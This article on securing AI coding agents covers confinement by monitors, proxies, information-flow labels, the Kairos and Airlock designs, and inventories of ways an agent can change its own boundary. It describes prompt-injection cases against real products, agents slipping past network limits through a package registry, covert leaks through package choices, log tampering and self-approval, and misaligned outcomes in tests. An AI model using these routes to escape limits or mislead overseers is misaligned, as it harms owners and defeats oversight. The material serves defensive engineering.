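A reasonable sceptic could conclude from the best of these numbers that strict limits are a waste of effort. With auto mode on, none of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in a browser succeeded, and results have mostly improved from one model to the next. Limits outside the model take work to set up and stop some tasks from finishing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges both these drawbacks and the value of model-level defences.

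It replies that a model can't be the only boundary because instructions in plain language are ambiguous, so even an honest model has to guess what its user has authorised. A model's behaviour can also change from one run to the next or with small changes in its input, whereas a reference monitor applies the same rule each time. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers can get past both by combining an attack on each.

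Resistance to prompt injection does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes or wrong goals. GPT-6 Astra resists nearly all of OpenAI's test injections, but it still produced misaligned outcomes in about 3% of the deliberately difficult tasks in OpenAI's workplace tests.

When an agent is exposed to an attack, the expected loss is roughly the chance that the attack succeeds times the damage the agent can then do. A more robust model lowers that chance and tighter outside limits reduce the damage. The two reductions multiply, so an owner who has one still gains from the other.

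The opposite objection is that a capable enough model will break any boundary, making limits pointless for the models that most need them. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident lends this some support. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes that failure to gaps in how the boundary was built, and argues that explicit rules at least let engineers find such gaps by analysis before an agent does. That is a good reason to keep improving boundaries, but any particular boundary may still fail, so the stronger assumptions about the sandbox and the host matter.

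### The confused deputy

A hijacked agent can often do what the attacker wants with the permissions it already has. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held a billing file that users had no permission to change. A user told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

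The build agent acts on behalf of its developer. If it holds a token for all the developer's repositories, a stranger can try to make it misuse that access by planting text in a public bug report. A sandbox won't help, because the agent is allowed to read those repositories.

The usual remedy is to set the sensitive part of a request in advance. Vercel gives the example of a tool that fetches a customer's analytics. If the model fills in the customer's identity, it can fetch anyone's data. The software can prevent this by setting the identity when it creates the tool, so that the model can choose only the dates. For the build agent, the software would set the repository. Limiting the agent to what its user is allowed to see isn't enough, because the developer is allowed to see everything.

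### Credentials and outgoing traffic

An agent can use a credential without seeing it. The agent sends its request without the credential to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the request, adds the credential and forwards the request. A hijacked agent therefore cannot copy the credential, and if the credential expires with the session, the agent's access ends then. Until then, it can still act through the proxy, so the proxy has to check what each request does as well as where it goes.

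Kairos only partly accounts for a compromised agent. Its prototype leaves the agent's credentials inside the virtual machine, where a hijacked agent can read them. The agent needs the monitor's permission to send them anywhere except to the model's provider, whose traffic the monitor logs and lets through. Hempel and colleagues assume that the provider doesn't work with the attacker.

A list of allowed destinations limits where stolen data can go, but a permitted site may host pages that an attacker controls. For example, allowing a code-hosting service allows every public repository on it unless the filter also checks which one the agent is writing to. Data can also leave through other programs. Vercel describes a leak from GitLab's coding assistant in which the user's browser made the outgoing request while displaying the agent's answer. The owner therefore has to treat the agent's output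 as untrusted wherever another program will process it.

### Private data, untrusted content and labels

Parkinson and colleagues' scheme forbids combining untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out, which suggests splitting the work between agents. One agent could read public bug reports without access to private code, while another works on the code without seeing the reports. The first agent may pass on only restricted values, such as a version number or a package name from a fixed list, which leave little room for a hidden instruction.

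The separation has to cover stored memory too, because starting a new session gives no protection if it loads notes from the compromised one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hostile document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, and the app then leaked the user's later conversations.

Splitting doesn't suit every task. A repair may depend on the exact wording of an error message and on the code that caused it. Information-flow control tries to handle such cases by attaching labels to data and following them as the data moves. One label records integrity, or whether the data came from a trusted source. The other records confidentiality, or who may receive it. When a program combines several inputs, the result takes the worst of each:

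integrity of output = lowest integrity among the inputs

confidentiality of output = highest confidentiality among the inputs

Suppose the build agent reads private code, which is trusted and confidential, and then an error page from the registry, which is untrusted and public. Whatever the agent writes next counts as both untrusted and confidential, so it may not be sent to a public site or used to decide where other data goes. These restrictions are right for a message that contains stolen code, but they also apply to a "build finished" note, because nobody can yet tell which inputs shaped a given piece of a model's output.

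After a few such steps, nearly everything carries the most restrictive labels and the agent can do almost nothing. Engineers call this label explosion. Finer labels, such as one for each message or website, help somewhat. Researchers are also trying to measure how much each input contributes to an output. They remove or alter the input and check whether the agent's action changes, or they study the model's internal workings.

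Owners need exceptions, but attackers can target each one. Declassification releases specific confidential data, such as the pass or fail result of a build. Endorsement accepts specific untrusted data for a stated purpose, such as a package name that appears on an approved list. A digital signature can support an exception by proving who wrote a document, but a genuine document can still be wrong or malicious.

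Attacks on real products make the effort easier to justify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven of them and finds a failure of information flow in every one.

### Kairos and the delayed decision

Kairos combines several of these measures. Hempel and colleagues run an unmodified agent in a virtual machine whose file, network and control channels all pass through a monitor on the host. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent both reach the monitor as file operations and network requests, so the monitor doesn't depend on the agent to declare what it is doing.

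For each action that would have an effect outside, the monitor works through a short policy:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. Otherwise, the monitor checks whether the values that steer the action, such as its destination or the command it runs, came from a trusted source. It also checks whether the destination may receive the data. If both checks succeed, it releases the action.
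3. If either check fails, it defers the action.

The new part of Kairos is deferral, which postpones the decision on a risky change until a reviewer can see what followed. Suppose an online guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the project's history. The script could be malicious, but many legitimate guides give similar instructions, so refusing would disrupt ordinary work. Kairos writes the script to a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. If the script later tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks that request, and a reviewer who sees the whole sequence can discard the script before it reaches the real project.

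The reviewer may be a person or a language model. It can release or refuse only the actions the policy has deferred, and it can't override the policy's refusals. Some actions can't be put off. If the agent needs the content of a web page to continue, for example, the reviewer has to decide before the request goes out.

Hempel and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn's open-ended tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. In AutoDojo, an attacking model rewrites each injection over six rounds.

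| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with Kairos | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

CaMeL, which sets its program before the work starts, allowed fewer attacks than Kairos on AgentDojo, 0.2%, but completed only 38.0% of the tasks when not attacked. Progent allowed 7.7% of the adaptive attacker's attacks, slightly fewer than Kairos, and completed slightly fewer tasks.

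When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every action it would have deferred to the reviewer, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks instead of 85.1%. The security therefore came from the fixed policy, while the reviewer let the agent complete tasks that the stricter monitor would have blocked. In runs without attacks, the policy allowed 83% of actions without review, and the reviewer wrongly refused only one of those that reached it. The reviews increased the number of tokens the models processed by 17.7%, or by 33.6% under attack.

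The results have limits. The attack rates don't reflect any protection from the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulate their tools and the researchers connected the policy and the reviewer to them through an adapter. The agents were also older models. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, largely because later steps depended on actions that Kairos was still holding. The adaptive attacker could see only whether it had succeeded, so an attacker that knew the reviewer's design might succeed more than 8.8% of the time. The tested attacker's successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

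Kairos also avoids label explosion by comparing the values in an outgoing action with values the agent has read, ignoring capitals and spaces, instead of tracking data through the model. An agent that disguises a secret before sending it defeats this confidentiality check. Kairos excludes such an agent from its claims about which actions the monitor releases, and guarantees only that every action must still pass the monitor. It therefore firmly confines an agent with the wrong goals, but its check on which actions to let through is weaker.

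### What the build agent can reach

This example uses invented but plausible numbers to illustrate what these measures could do for the agent repairing a build. Say its developer has a 90-day token that can read and change 30 private repositories, and keeps five other credentials on the same machine. At first the agent runs under the developer's account with open network access. The owner then moves it to a virtual machine with one repository, a 30-minute session and a proxy that holds the credentials.

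| If someone hijacks the agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Private repositories it can read | 30 | 1 |
| Repositories it can change | 30 | 1, on a single branch |
| Credentials it can copy | 6 | 0 |
| Places it can send data | Anywhere | That branch, and package requests to the registry |
| Longest time the access lasts | 90 days | 30 minutes |

Possible access falls from 30 × 90 × 24 = 64,800 repository-hours to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. That drop exaggerates the gain, since copying a repository takes seconds. The number of repositories at risk is a better measure, and it falls by a factor of 30. If a more robust model also made hijackings ten times rarer, the expected number of exposed repositories would fall by a factor of 300.

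The agent can still leak a small amount of data through the registry, because it chooses which packages to request. Suppose the proxy allows 400 package names and 50 requests per session. Each request can carry at most log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits, so 50 requests can carry about 432 bits, or 54 bytes, to anyone who can watch them. Their timing could carry somewhat more. This is far too little to leak the source code, but enough to leak a short password that someone left in it. The agent could leak much more if the proxy let it request any name.

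The agent can also still write to its branch, which its job requires. A hijacked agent could hide a flaw in the repair, and limits on what the agent can read or send would not stop a colleague from merging it. The other figures in the right-hand column hold only while the agent cannot edit the proxy's rules, extend its own session or add names to the list of packages.

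## Listing everything through which the boundary can be changed

The build agent's owner has blocked the agent from changing the proxy's rules, the session length or the package list. The agent can still write source code, build files and notes for its next session. Some of these will later influence a program or person with more power than the agent, so the owner needs a list of those.

### Questions to ask about each object

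The inventory starts with everything the agent can create, change, rename or delete, whether directly or through its tools, its subagents and the services that accept its requests. For each object, the owner asks:

1. Which program or person reads it later?
2. What privileges does that reader have, and do the agent's limits apply to it?
3. Could the reader's response change a permission, or the code that enforces one?
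4. What else does the reader change as a result?

Anything the fourth question turns up goes on the list too, and the owner asks the same questions about it. If W(0) is the set of objects the agent can write itself, each round gives

W(n+1) = W(n) ∪ {objects that readers of W(n) change because of what they read}

The owner stops when a round adds nothing new. If the final set contains a permission file or part of the monitor, the agent may be able to change its own boundary, even if it can't open that file. For example, the agent edits a test, a build server runs the test, and the server's account can edit the project's access settings. This check extends the O'Hara test to programs that somebody can steer.

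In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) recommend asking similar questions, including which components read what the agent writes and which of them run code outside the agent's policy. They write for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for these hand-offs, but an owner can ask the questions without buying the product.

Each object then gets one of three decisions:

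- *Deny writes* if the job doesn't require the agent to change the object and the reader has more privilege than the agent.
- *Review* if the job does require it and a person can look before the reader acts.
- *Accept* if the reader works under the same limits as the agent, or can do no serious harm with what it reads.

Cohen and colleagues note that on a developer's own machine, a privileged program may pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it, which leaves no time for a review.

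The inventory should list objects as well as file names, because one file can have several names and some programs recognise a folder by its contents, whatever its name. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to a check that approved a name while a later step acted on something else.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares eleven attacks with five security principles. One attack can violate several of them.

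| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data doesn't reach places that may not receive it | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes the monitor's check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts or misconfigure rules | 2 |

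One of the two tampering cases is the attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory. In the other, the coding agent Amp changed its own configuration file, which led to unauthorised commands running on the developer's machine.

These counts don't measure how common each failure is, because ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, J. Rehberger. The classification also involves judgement. The paper mentions tampering when it describes an attack on the code editor Cursor, but its table doesn't list that attack as a tampering case. Still, most of the attacks succeeded without changing the boundary, so a list of ways to change it can't replace tight limits on what the agent can reach.

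### Files that the agent and its harness read back

The simplest kind of entry in the inventory is a configuration file like Amp's, which the harness reads to determine what the agent may do. Codex and Claude Code normally protect the folders that hold their settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises owners to base a custom permission profile on a built-in one, because a profile written from scratch may lack these protections.

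For Claude Code, the list should include a project's settings files. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, these files can start a terminal session in a mode that accepts file edits without asking, but they can't turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission checks, and asking Claude in the chat to change modes has no effect.

Files that define hooks, skills and tools have a similar effect. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically on events such as a user submitting a prompt. Skills are packages of instructions that may include scripts, and tool configurations can contain the commands that start a tool. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that hooks and tool start-up commands often run outside the sandbox. A malicious hook saved in a shared repository can also affect everyone who copies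 the repository.

Instruction files and memory usually can't grant permissions, but they can change how the agent uses the ones it has. If the build agent reads a hostile error message and saves "always fetch missing packages from this address", its next session starts with new credentials and the attacker's instruction already loaded.

NVIDIA would block the agent from changing any of its configuration files, including hooks, skills and instruction files, even with the user's approval. Only the user could edit them, by hand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would allow changes to security-critical configuration with a person's approval. NVIDIA's rule seems better for permission files and hooks, since these rarely need changing and users approve nearly every prompt they see. It is harder to justify for project notes, which agents can usefully keep up to date. The agent could propose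 changes to the notes in a separate file, and the owner could copy over the good ones.

### Programs outside the sandbox

An agent can stay within its sandbox and still affect the machine outside it, because a trusted program outside may later act on a file the agent wrote. Cohen and colleagues reported seven weaknesses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and almost none required the agent to break out of the sandbox. The agent could write to the project folder, and programs outside the sandbox treated some of the folder's contents as configuration or code to run.

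Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch the two flaws in Antigravity, which it considered hard to exploit. A developer would first have to trust a malicious repository or be deceived in some other way. That makes an attack harder, but developers routinely run agents on other people's code.

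Zed's *Sandboxing* documentation describes a sandbox for the code editor's built-in agent. It covers the agent's terminal commands and its tool for fetching web pages. It doesn't cover the editor itself, extensions, the built-in version-control client, ordinary terminal tabs or language servers (programs that analyse code while a developer works on it). Some of these run code from the project. For instance, if the agent edits a build file inside the sandbox, that file runs outside the sandbox when the developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal.

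Zed says it designed the sandbox to withstand a determined attacker who controls the project's files, but the sandbox offers no protection when a program outside it runs those files. Zed therefore keeps version-control metadata read-only for sandboxed commands, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else. It also suggests turning off language servers that run project code and reading the agent's changes before committing them.

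Commey tested how much such rules help. In eight scripted attacks, a compromised agent left behind a file for another program to use after the session. All eight succeeded against an ordinary command sandbox, which Commey modelled on those in current products. None succeeded against Commey's prototype, which restricts the files that other programs are known to run or take instructions from. It blocked three and held five for review. Those five failed because nobody approved them, so a careless reviewer could have let them through.

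The prototype's rules cover only the later readers that Commey knew about. When a developer installs a new tool that runs files from the project, somebody has to add a rule for it. Commey also concedes that only a review of the change itself, not a rule, can settle whether an edit to a build file or test is safe, because the agent often has to edit those files to do its job.

Build files can also expose data. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines projects in which the compiler needs a file that the agent isn't supposed to see. It counts the build files among the trusted components, because a build recipe that the agent can edit could reveal the protected file even though the agent's access rules for that file would still look correct.

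### Borrowed authority

Some entries in the inventory matter because they let the agent act through someone else's authority.

A *credential* may allow changes to a service's own permissions. A token that can administer a repository can probably change who may write to it, so the owner should check what each credential can do to the service's settings as well as its data. The list should also include old credentials. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes accumulate secrets and code from earlier work, and recommends destroying and rebuilding them after each task or on a schedule, such as weekly.

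A *subagent* reads the instructions its parent writes and may inherit the parent's environment. Zhang and Zhang argue that permission to create a subagent shouldn't include permission to pass on everything the parent can do. If a subagent starts under looser rules than its parent, the parent can bypass its own rules by delegating.

A *shared service* uses its own privileges to act on the agent's requests, as the package registry did when OpenAI's agents used it to get past their network limits. The owner should ask what the service can reach, who else can read what the agent stores there, and whether the service stores anything that a monitor relies on. The owner should ask the same questions about background programs on the developer's machine, especially if those programs can start others outside the sandbox.

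### Logs and approval screens

People also act on what the agent writes. If an owner extends an agent's access because its log shows a month of careful work, an agent that can edit the log has a way to change its permissions. Even without changing existing entries, it can write misleading new ones about what it did.

When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent's own process, the agent could delete records from the audit log and approve its own request by editing the stored approvals. In the full prototype, a separate program writes and signs each record and includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous record, so changing an old record breaks the chain of hashes. Deleting the newest records leaves the rest of the chain intact, so someone has to keep the hash of a recent record elsewhere to detect the loss.

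An approval screen usually shows text that the agent wrote. Zed, for example, requires the agent to give a reason when it asks for wider access, and shows that reason to the user. A compromised agent will give a plausible reason. If the user chooses "always", Zed saves the answer in a settings file as a lasting rule.

The list should also include the channel that carries replies to approval prompts. Fei and colleagues found that a reply to a Claude Code approval prompt could change the policy, and that the settings didn't record who had written each rule. An owner who delegates approvals to another program should find out whether that program can only answer yes or no, or can also change the policy.

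### When an old grant no longer fits

An inventory describes one agent at one point in time. Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change after which an earlier permission may no longer suit the agent or its task.

| What changes | Example | Why the old grant may not fit | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction, hook or lasting memory | The agent may choose different actions | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the grant allowed for this change |
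| Capability | A new tool or credential, or a new version of an old tool | The same task may now have larger effects | Recalculate the permissions, then narrow them or ask for more |
| Delegation | A new subagent, or an existing one with a different model | The user never assessed the agent that now holds the authority | Give the subagent less authority, tied to its part of the task |
| Task or phase | From testing a repair to publishing it | The next action may be harder to undo | Use separate permissions for each phase |
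| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting rule | An outsider may steer the agent with no visible change to its model or tools | Track sources, limit what persists, and review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A different sandbox, approval rule or log | The protection that made the grant safe may be weaker | Stop, and leave the update to someone with higher authority |

The classes overlap. For example, a saved note based on a hostile error message changes both the control state and the trust context. Not every change requires new permission, since a grant can specify in advance which changes leave it valid.

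The phase of a task is the easiest of these to overlook. Zhang and Zhang define what an agent needs as a family of sets of effects, where S is the state of the agent and its surroundings and q is the current step of the task:

Need(S, q) = {X : at least one plan completes q from S using only effects in X}

While the build agent edits and tests its repair, a sufficient set might be {change local files, run tests}. When it moves on to publishing the repair, every sufficient set must also include updating the remote branch. The model, harness and tools may all stay the same. An owner who checks only whether the tools have changed would see no reason to look again, although the agent is about to affect other people's work for the first time.

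If the owner cancels the grant whenever any file in the agent changes, harmless updates will keep interrupting the work. Checking the list of tools can miss a change, because the remote service behind a tool can change while the tool keeps its name.

If an agent's permissions depend on the phase of its work, the inventory should include whatever records the phase. An agent that can declare testing finished can give itself the permissions for publishing. The build server could instead record that testing is finished once the tests pass, though the agent may have written some of them.

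Zhang and Zhang support their classes with a formal argument and examples, but they haven't measured how often each kind of change causes trouble. The classes are most useful as a list of when to repeat the inventory.

### The build agent's inventory

The build agent still has its own virtual machine and a single branch it can write to. Suppose a build server tests the branch and a colleague decides whether to merge it.

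| Object | Later reader | Reader's privilege | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy rules and package list | The proxy | Controls all outgoing traffic | Deny writes |
| Permission files, hooks and tool configurations | The harness | Sets the agent's permissions and may run commands outside the sandbox | Deny writes |
| Instruction files and skills | Later sessions, and colleagues' agents | Whatever permissions those agents hold | Deny writes, but let the agent propose changes |
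| Notes for the current session | The same agent | The same limits | Accept, and delete them when the session ends |
| Editor settings and version-control metadata | Programs on the developer's machine | The developer's full account | Deny writes |
| Source code, tests and build files | The build server, then colleagues | The server's credentials, then the colleagues' accounts | Review before any privileged build and before merging |
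| Credentials and their expiry times | The proxy | Write access to one branch | Deny writes |
| Instructions to a subagent | The subagent | No more than the parent's permissions | Accept if the same sandbox and time limit apply |
| Package requests | The registry | Its own network access | Accept for listed packages |
| Shared package store | Other agents and builds | The permissions of each reader | Deny writes |
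| Audit log | The owner | Can widen or withdraw permissions | Deny writes, and let the monitor record actions |
| Reason given in a permission request | The developer | Can widen permissions | Review against the exact change requested |

The row for source code, tests and build files is the riskiest, because the agent can't do its job without changing them. Many build servers start a build as soon as a branch changes, before anyone has read the change. The owner could run those first builds on a machine with no credentials and no network access to the rest of the company, and run privileged builds only on code that a colleague has approved. The first builds then need no review, because the machine running them has little access that the code could misuse.

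Denying writes can also block legitimate work. Commey's prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven full workflows. One of the failures involved setting up a separate Python environment, which the prototype restricts partly because other programs may later run code from it. In such cases, the owner can prepare the environment before the agent starts, or build it inside a virtual machine that no outside program reads from.

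An owner should also expect the first version of the table to miss something. While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the prototype. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the problem the prototype was meant to solve.

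## Placing enforcement outside the agent's control

The build agent's inventory marks seven of its twelve objects "deny writes". The mechanism that refuses those writes could be a sentence in the agent's prompt, a server that another company runs, or one of several options in between. The choice determines what has to go wrong before the agent can change its own rules, and how much information the mechanism has about what the agent is doing.

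| Where the check runs | What must fail before the agent can change the rules | What the check can see |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The model's obedience | Whatever the model has read, including hostile text |
| The harness | The harness's code, or the protection of its settings files | Each tool call and its arguments |
| The operating system | The kernel, or a trusted program outside the sandbox | Files, processes and connections |
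| A supervisor in a separate container | The kernel that both containers share, or the supervisor | Requests that leave the agent's container |
| A supervisor outside the agent's virtual machine | The hypervisor, a virtual device or the supervisor | Requests that leave the agent's machine |
| A supervisor in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine | The processor's isolation, its firmware or the supervisor's machine | Requests that leave the agent's machine |
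| The remote service that owns the resource | The service's own access checks, or an administrator's credential | The account, the record and the operation |

### Prompts and harness checks

A rule in a prompt is very easy to write, and it can set limits that no file permission can, such as "don't change anything the finance team relies on". But only the model enforces it, so an agent can break the rule without changing it.

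Many products still depend on such rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation. It found that 5 of 14 policy layers rely on the model to obey them, including the project instruction files in Claude Code and Cursor. Ordinary users are the least equipped to judge the risk, yet they tend to get the weakest protection because they mostly write their rules in plain language, which only the model applies. Developers and administrators can write rules that separate software enforces.

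A harness check adds little work beyond some configuration and the user's approval when a rule requires it. It has access to the name and arguments of each tool call, so it can distinguish reading a file from deleting one. However, its rules have to cover every dangerous call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a weakness in Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for one ordinary diagnostic command. An agent following hidden instructions could use that command to leak secrets.

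An agent may also be able to read the same file in two ways. The University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code that the built-in tools for reading and editing run inside the Claude Code program, while shell commands start separate programs. A rule that stops the built-in tool from reading a password file doesn't automatically stop a shell command from reading it.

The harness usually runs under the same user account as the agent's commands. Unless something else confines those commands, they can edit the harness's settings or the harness itself.

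### Operating-system restrictions

The kernel can provide that confinement. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can block the attempt.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

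The kernel can stop the build agent from writing outside the project, but it can't distinguish a repair from a backdoor, since both are writes to a source file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a semantic gap and compares it to the gap between an operating system and a web browser. The operating system can restrict which files the browser writes, but only the browser tracks which cookies belong to which website.

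These restrictions barely slow the agent down. Their main cost is configuration, because someone has to allow each folder and address the work requires.

### What current products do

Wang and colleagues rank the places where products enforce limits by how hard they are to bypass. Checks in application code rank lowest, followed by agent frameworks, operating systems, containers or virtual machines, and cloud platforms. A typical product combines two or three of these. Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the limits can change during a session.

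| Product | Where it enforces limits | Can the limits change during a session? |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | No sandbox | There are none to change |
| Claude Code | Application and operating system | They mostly widen |
| Gemini CLI | Operating system or container | They mostly widen |
| Cursor | Application and operating system | Administrators can widen or narrow them |
| Codex | Operating system | No, once the user has chosen a mode |
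| OpenClaw | Framework and container | They can widen or narrow |
| Manus | Virtual machine in the cloud | No |

The Codex row needs qualifying. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex relies on the operating system on a user's own machine, but its cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. The cloud version also deletes its secrets after setup, before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent can't misuse them.

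Codex's limits can also widen while the user's chosen mode stays the same, because OpenAI lets users write rules that allow particular commands to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a setting for commands outside its sandbox too, and Anthropic advises owners to read about the sandbox's limitations before relying on it as a hard control.

In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, limits mostly widen during a session, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call dominant among the products they surveyed. When a Claude Code user clicks "always allow", the product remembers the answer. They found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, with any support for narrowing limits, and none that showed users how far their permissions had grown over a session. The agent can't edit these limits directly, but each request it makes may widen them.

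### A network request through OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents, moves the decision about what an agent may do out of the agent's sandbox. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts. The user deals only with the *gateway*, which receives the policy and the credentials. The gateway starts a *supervisor* for each agent. The agent runs in a *sandbox* with a *broker*, a small unprivileged program. The supervisor and the sandbox can run in separate containers, which are groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart. A network rule outside the sandbox blocks every route out of it except the one to the supervisor.

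Suppose the build agent needs a package from the registry:

1. The package installer, running in the sandbox, tries to open a connection to the registry.
2. The broker intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor compares the destination with the policy. If the registry isn't on the list, the request ends here.
4. If the registry is on the list, the supervisor opens the real connection and adds any credential the request needs.
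5. The supervisor relays the data in both directions.

An agent that takes over the broker gains little network access, because the broker doesn't decide which connections to allow. The agent can invent requests, but the supervisor still checks them.

The weak point is the kernel, which both containers share. An agent that takes control of it can change the supervisor's policy in memory or switch the supervisor off. Using separate containers slows data transfer only slightly, though. In tests by Abdollahi and colleagues, data moved between two containers at most 13% slower than within one machine.

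### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, so taking over that kernel no longer gives the agent control of the supervisor, as long as the supervisor runs outside the virtual machine. If both run inside it, the virtual machine protects the host computer but not the policy.

The agent may also break out of the virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded from trials with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester blamed the amount of software the agent can attack, and noted that even a virtual display adds to it. That is a good reason to remove every virtual device the agent doesn't need. The tester's conclusion is weaker evidence about virtual machines whose owners have already removed those devices.

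A virtual machine uses more memory than a container and adds a second operating system to maintain. It also makes the agent harder to monitor, because the supervisor can observe requests leaving the machine but little of what the agent does inside.

### Airlock

The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read and change the machine's memory. Some newer processors offer confidential virtual machines, in which the hardware and a small layer of firmware protect the memory from the host. Airlock runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may control its whole virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be helping the agent.

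The build agent's request now takes a longer route:

1. The broker intercepts the connection attempt inside the agent's machine, as before.
2. It passes the request through a block of memory that only the two virtual machines can access. The firmware notifies the supervisor's machine without involving the host.
3. The supervisor treats the message as possibly hostile. It checks the destination and the type of web request, such as whether the request fetches data or submits it.
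4. A logging service in the supervisor's machine sends a record to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms the record.
5. The supervisor opens the connection through its own network hardware. The agent holds only a fake credential, and the supervisor substitutes the real one in requests to approved destinations.
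6. The reply comes back through the shared memory.

The agent's machine can't use any network or storage device independently. File requests also go to the supervisor's machine, where a monitor checks them against a separate file policy. An agent that has taken over its own kernel can send any request, but it can't choose the rules the supervisor's machine applies.

Abdollahi and colleagues make four guarantees, provided that the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's machine all work correctly:

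- File and network requests remain subject to the policy after the agent takes over its own machine.
- The agent can't read the real credentials directly.
- The host can't read or alter what passes between the two machines.
- The agent can't prevent or alter the log.

Two weaker guarantees still hold if part of this fails. If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the entries already in the outside ledger survive. The attacker could hide only the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests, though nobody can trust anything logged afterwards. If the agent finds another way onto the network, it still won't have the user's credentials.

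Airlock doesn't cover physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, attempts to make the system unavailable, or misuse of services that the policy allows. An agent and a host working together might still signal to each other through timing, and stored files need extra protection against someone restoring an old version. The user also has to write the right policy, since Airlock will enforce a wrong one.

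Airlock does not meet Anderson's third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify completely. It adds only about 12,600 lines of code, but the supervisor's machine runs a full Linux kernel, which the owner has to trust. The agent can reach that machine only through two virtual devices, which limits the opportunities for attack but doesn't make the kernel easier to verify.

### What Airlock costs

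Abdollahi and colleagues measured individual operations and then whole tasks. They ran the agent OpenClaw, using GPT-6.1 Sol, on 12 tasks, six times each, with and without Airlock.

| Measurement | Effect of Airlock |
|---|---|
| Socket throughput (how fast programs exchange data) | 51–70% lower |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% shorter, 30.9 instead of 35.3 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% longer, 374.5 instead of 171.8 microseconds |
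| Small file writes that must each reach the disk before the next | 35% lower throughput |
| Other file operations | At most 14% overhead |
| Average task | 7% longer, 91.4 instead of 85.7 seconds |
| Average task with the outside ledger | 11% longer, 95.0 instead of 85.7 seconds |

The large drop in throughput slows whole tasks only slightly because the agent spends over 70% of its time waiting for the model. An agent that moves large datasets would slow down more. Most of the ledger's overhead comes from new connections, each of which waits about a quarter of a second for confirmation.

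These figures are approximate. No commercial processor had the necessary features at the time, so Abdollahi and colleagues imitated them in software on a cheap development board. They expect lower overhead on processors that have these features. Their experiments tested whether the system works and how fast it runs, while the security guarantees rest on an analysis of the design.

Most developers can't use Airlock yet, but they can get much of its benefit by running the supervisor outside an ordinary virtual machine. The extra hardware protection matters most to organisations that run very capable models or don't trust whoever operates the host.

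### The service that owns the resource

The code-hosting service can block the build agent from changing any branch but its own, and this limit holds even if the agent controls its entire machine. To change the limit, the agent would have to exploit a flaw in the service or obtain a credential that can administer the repository.

The service also has information that no sandbox has. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym's agent whose limits covered which booking function it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A network filter can't fix this, because requests about different customers' reservations go to the same address. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, operation, resource and set of conditions.

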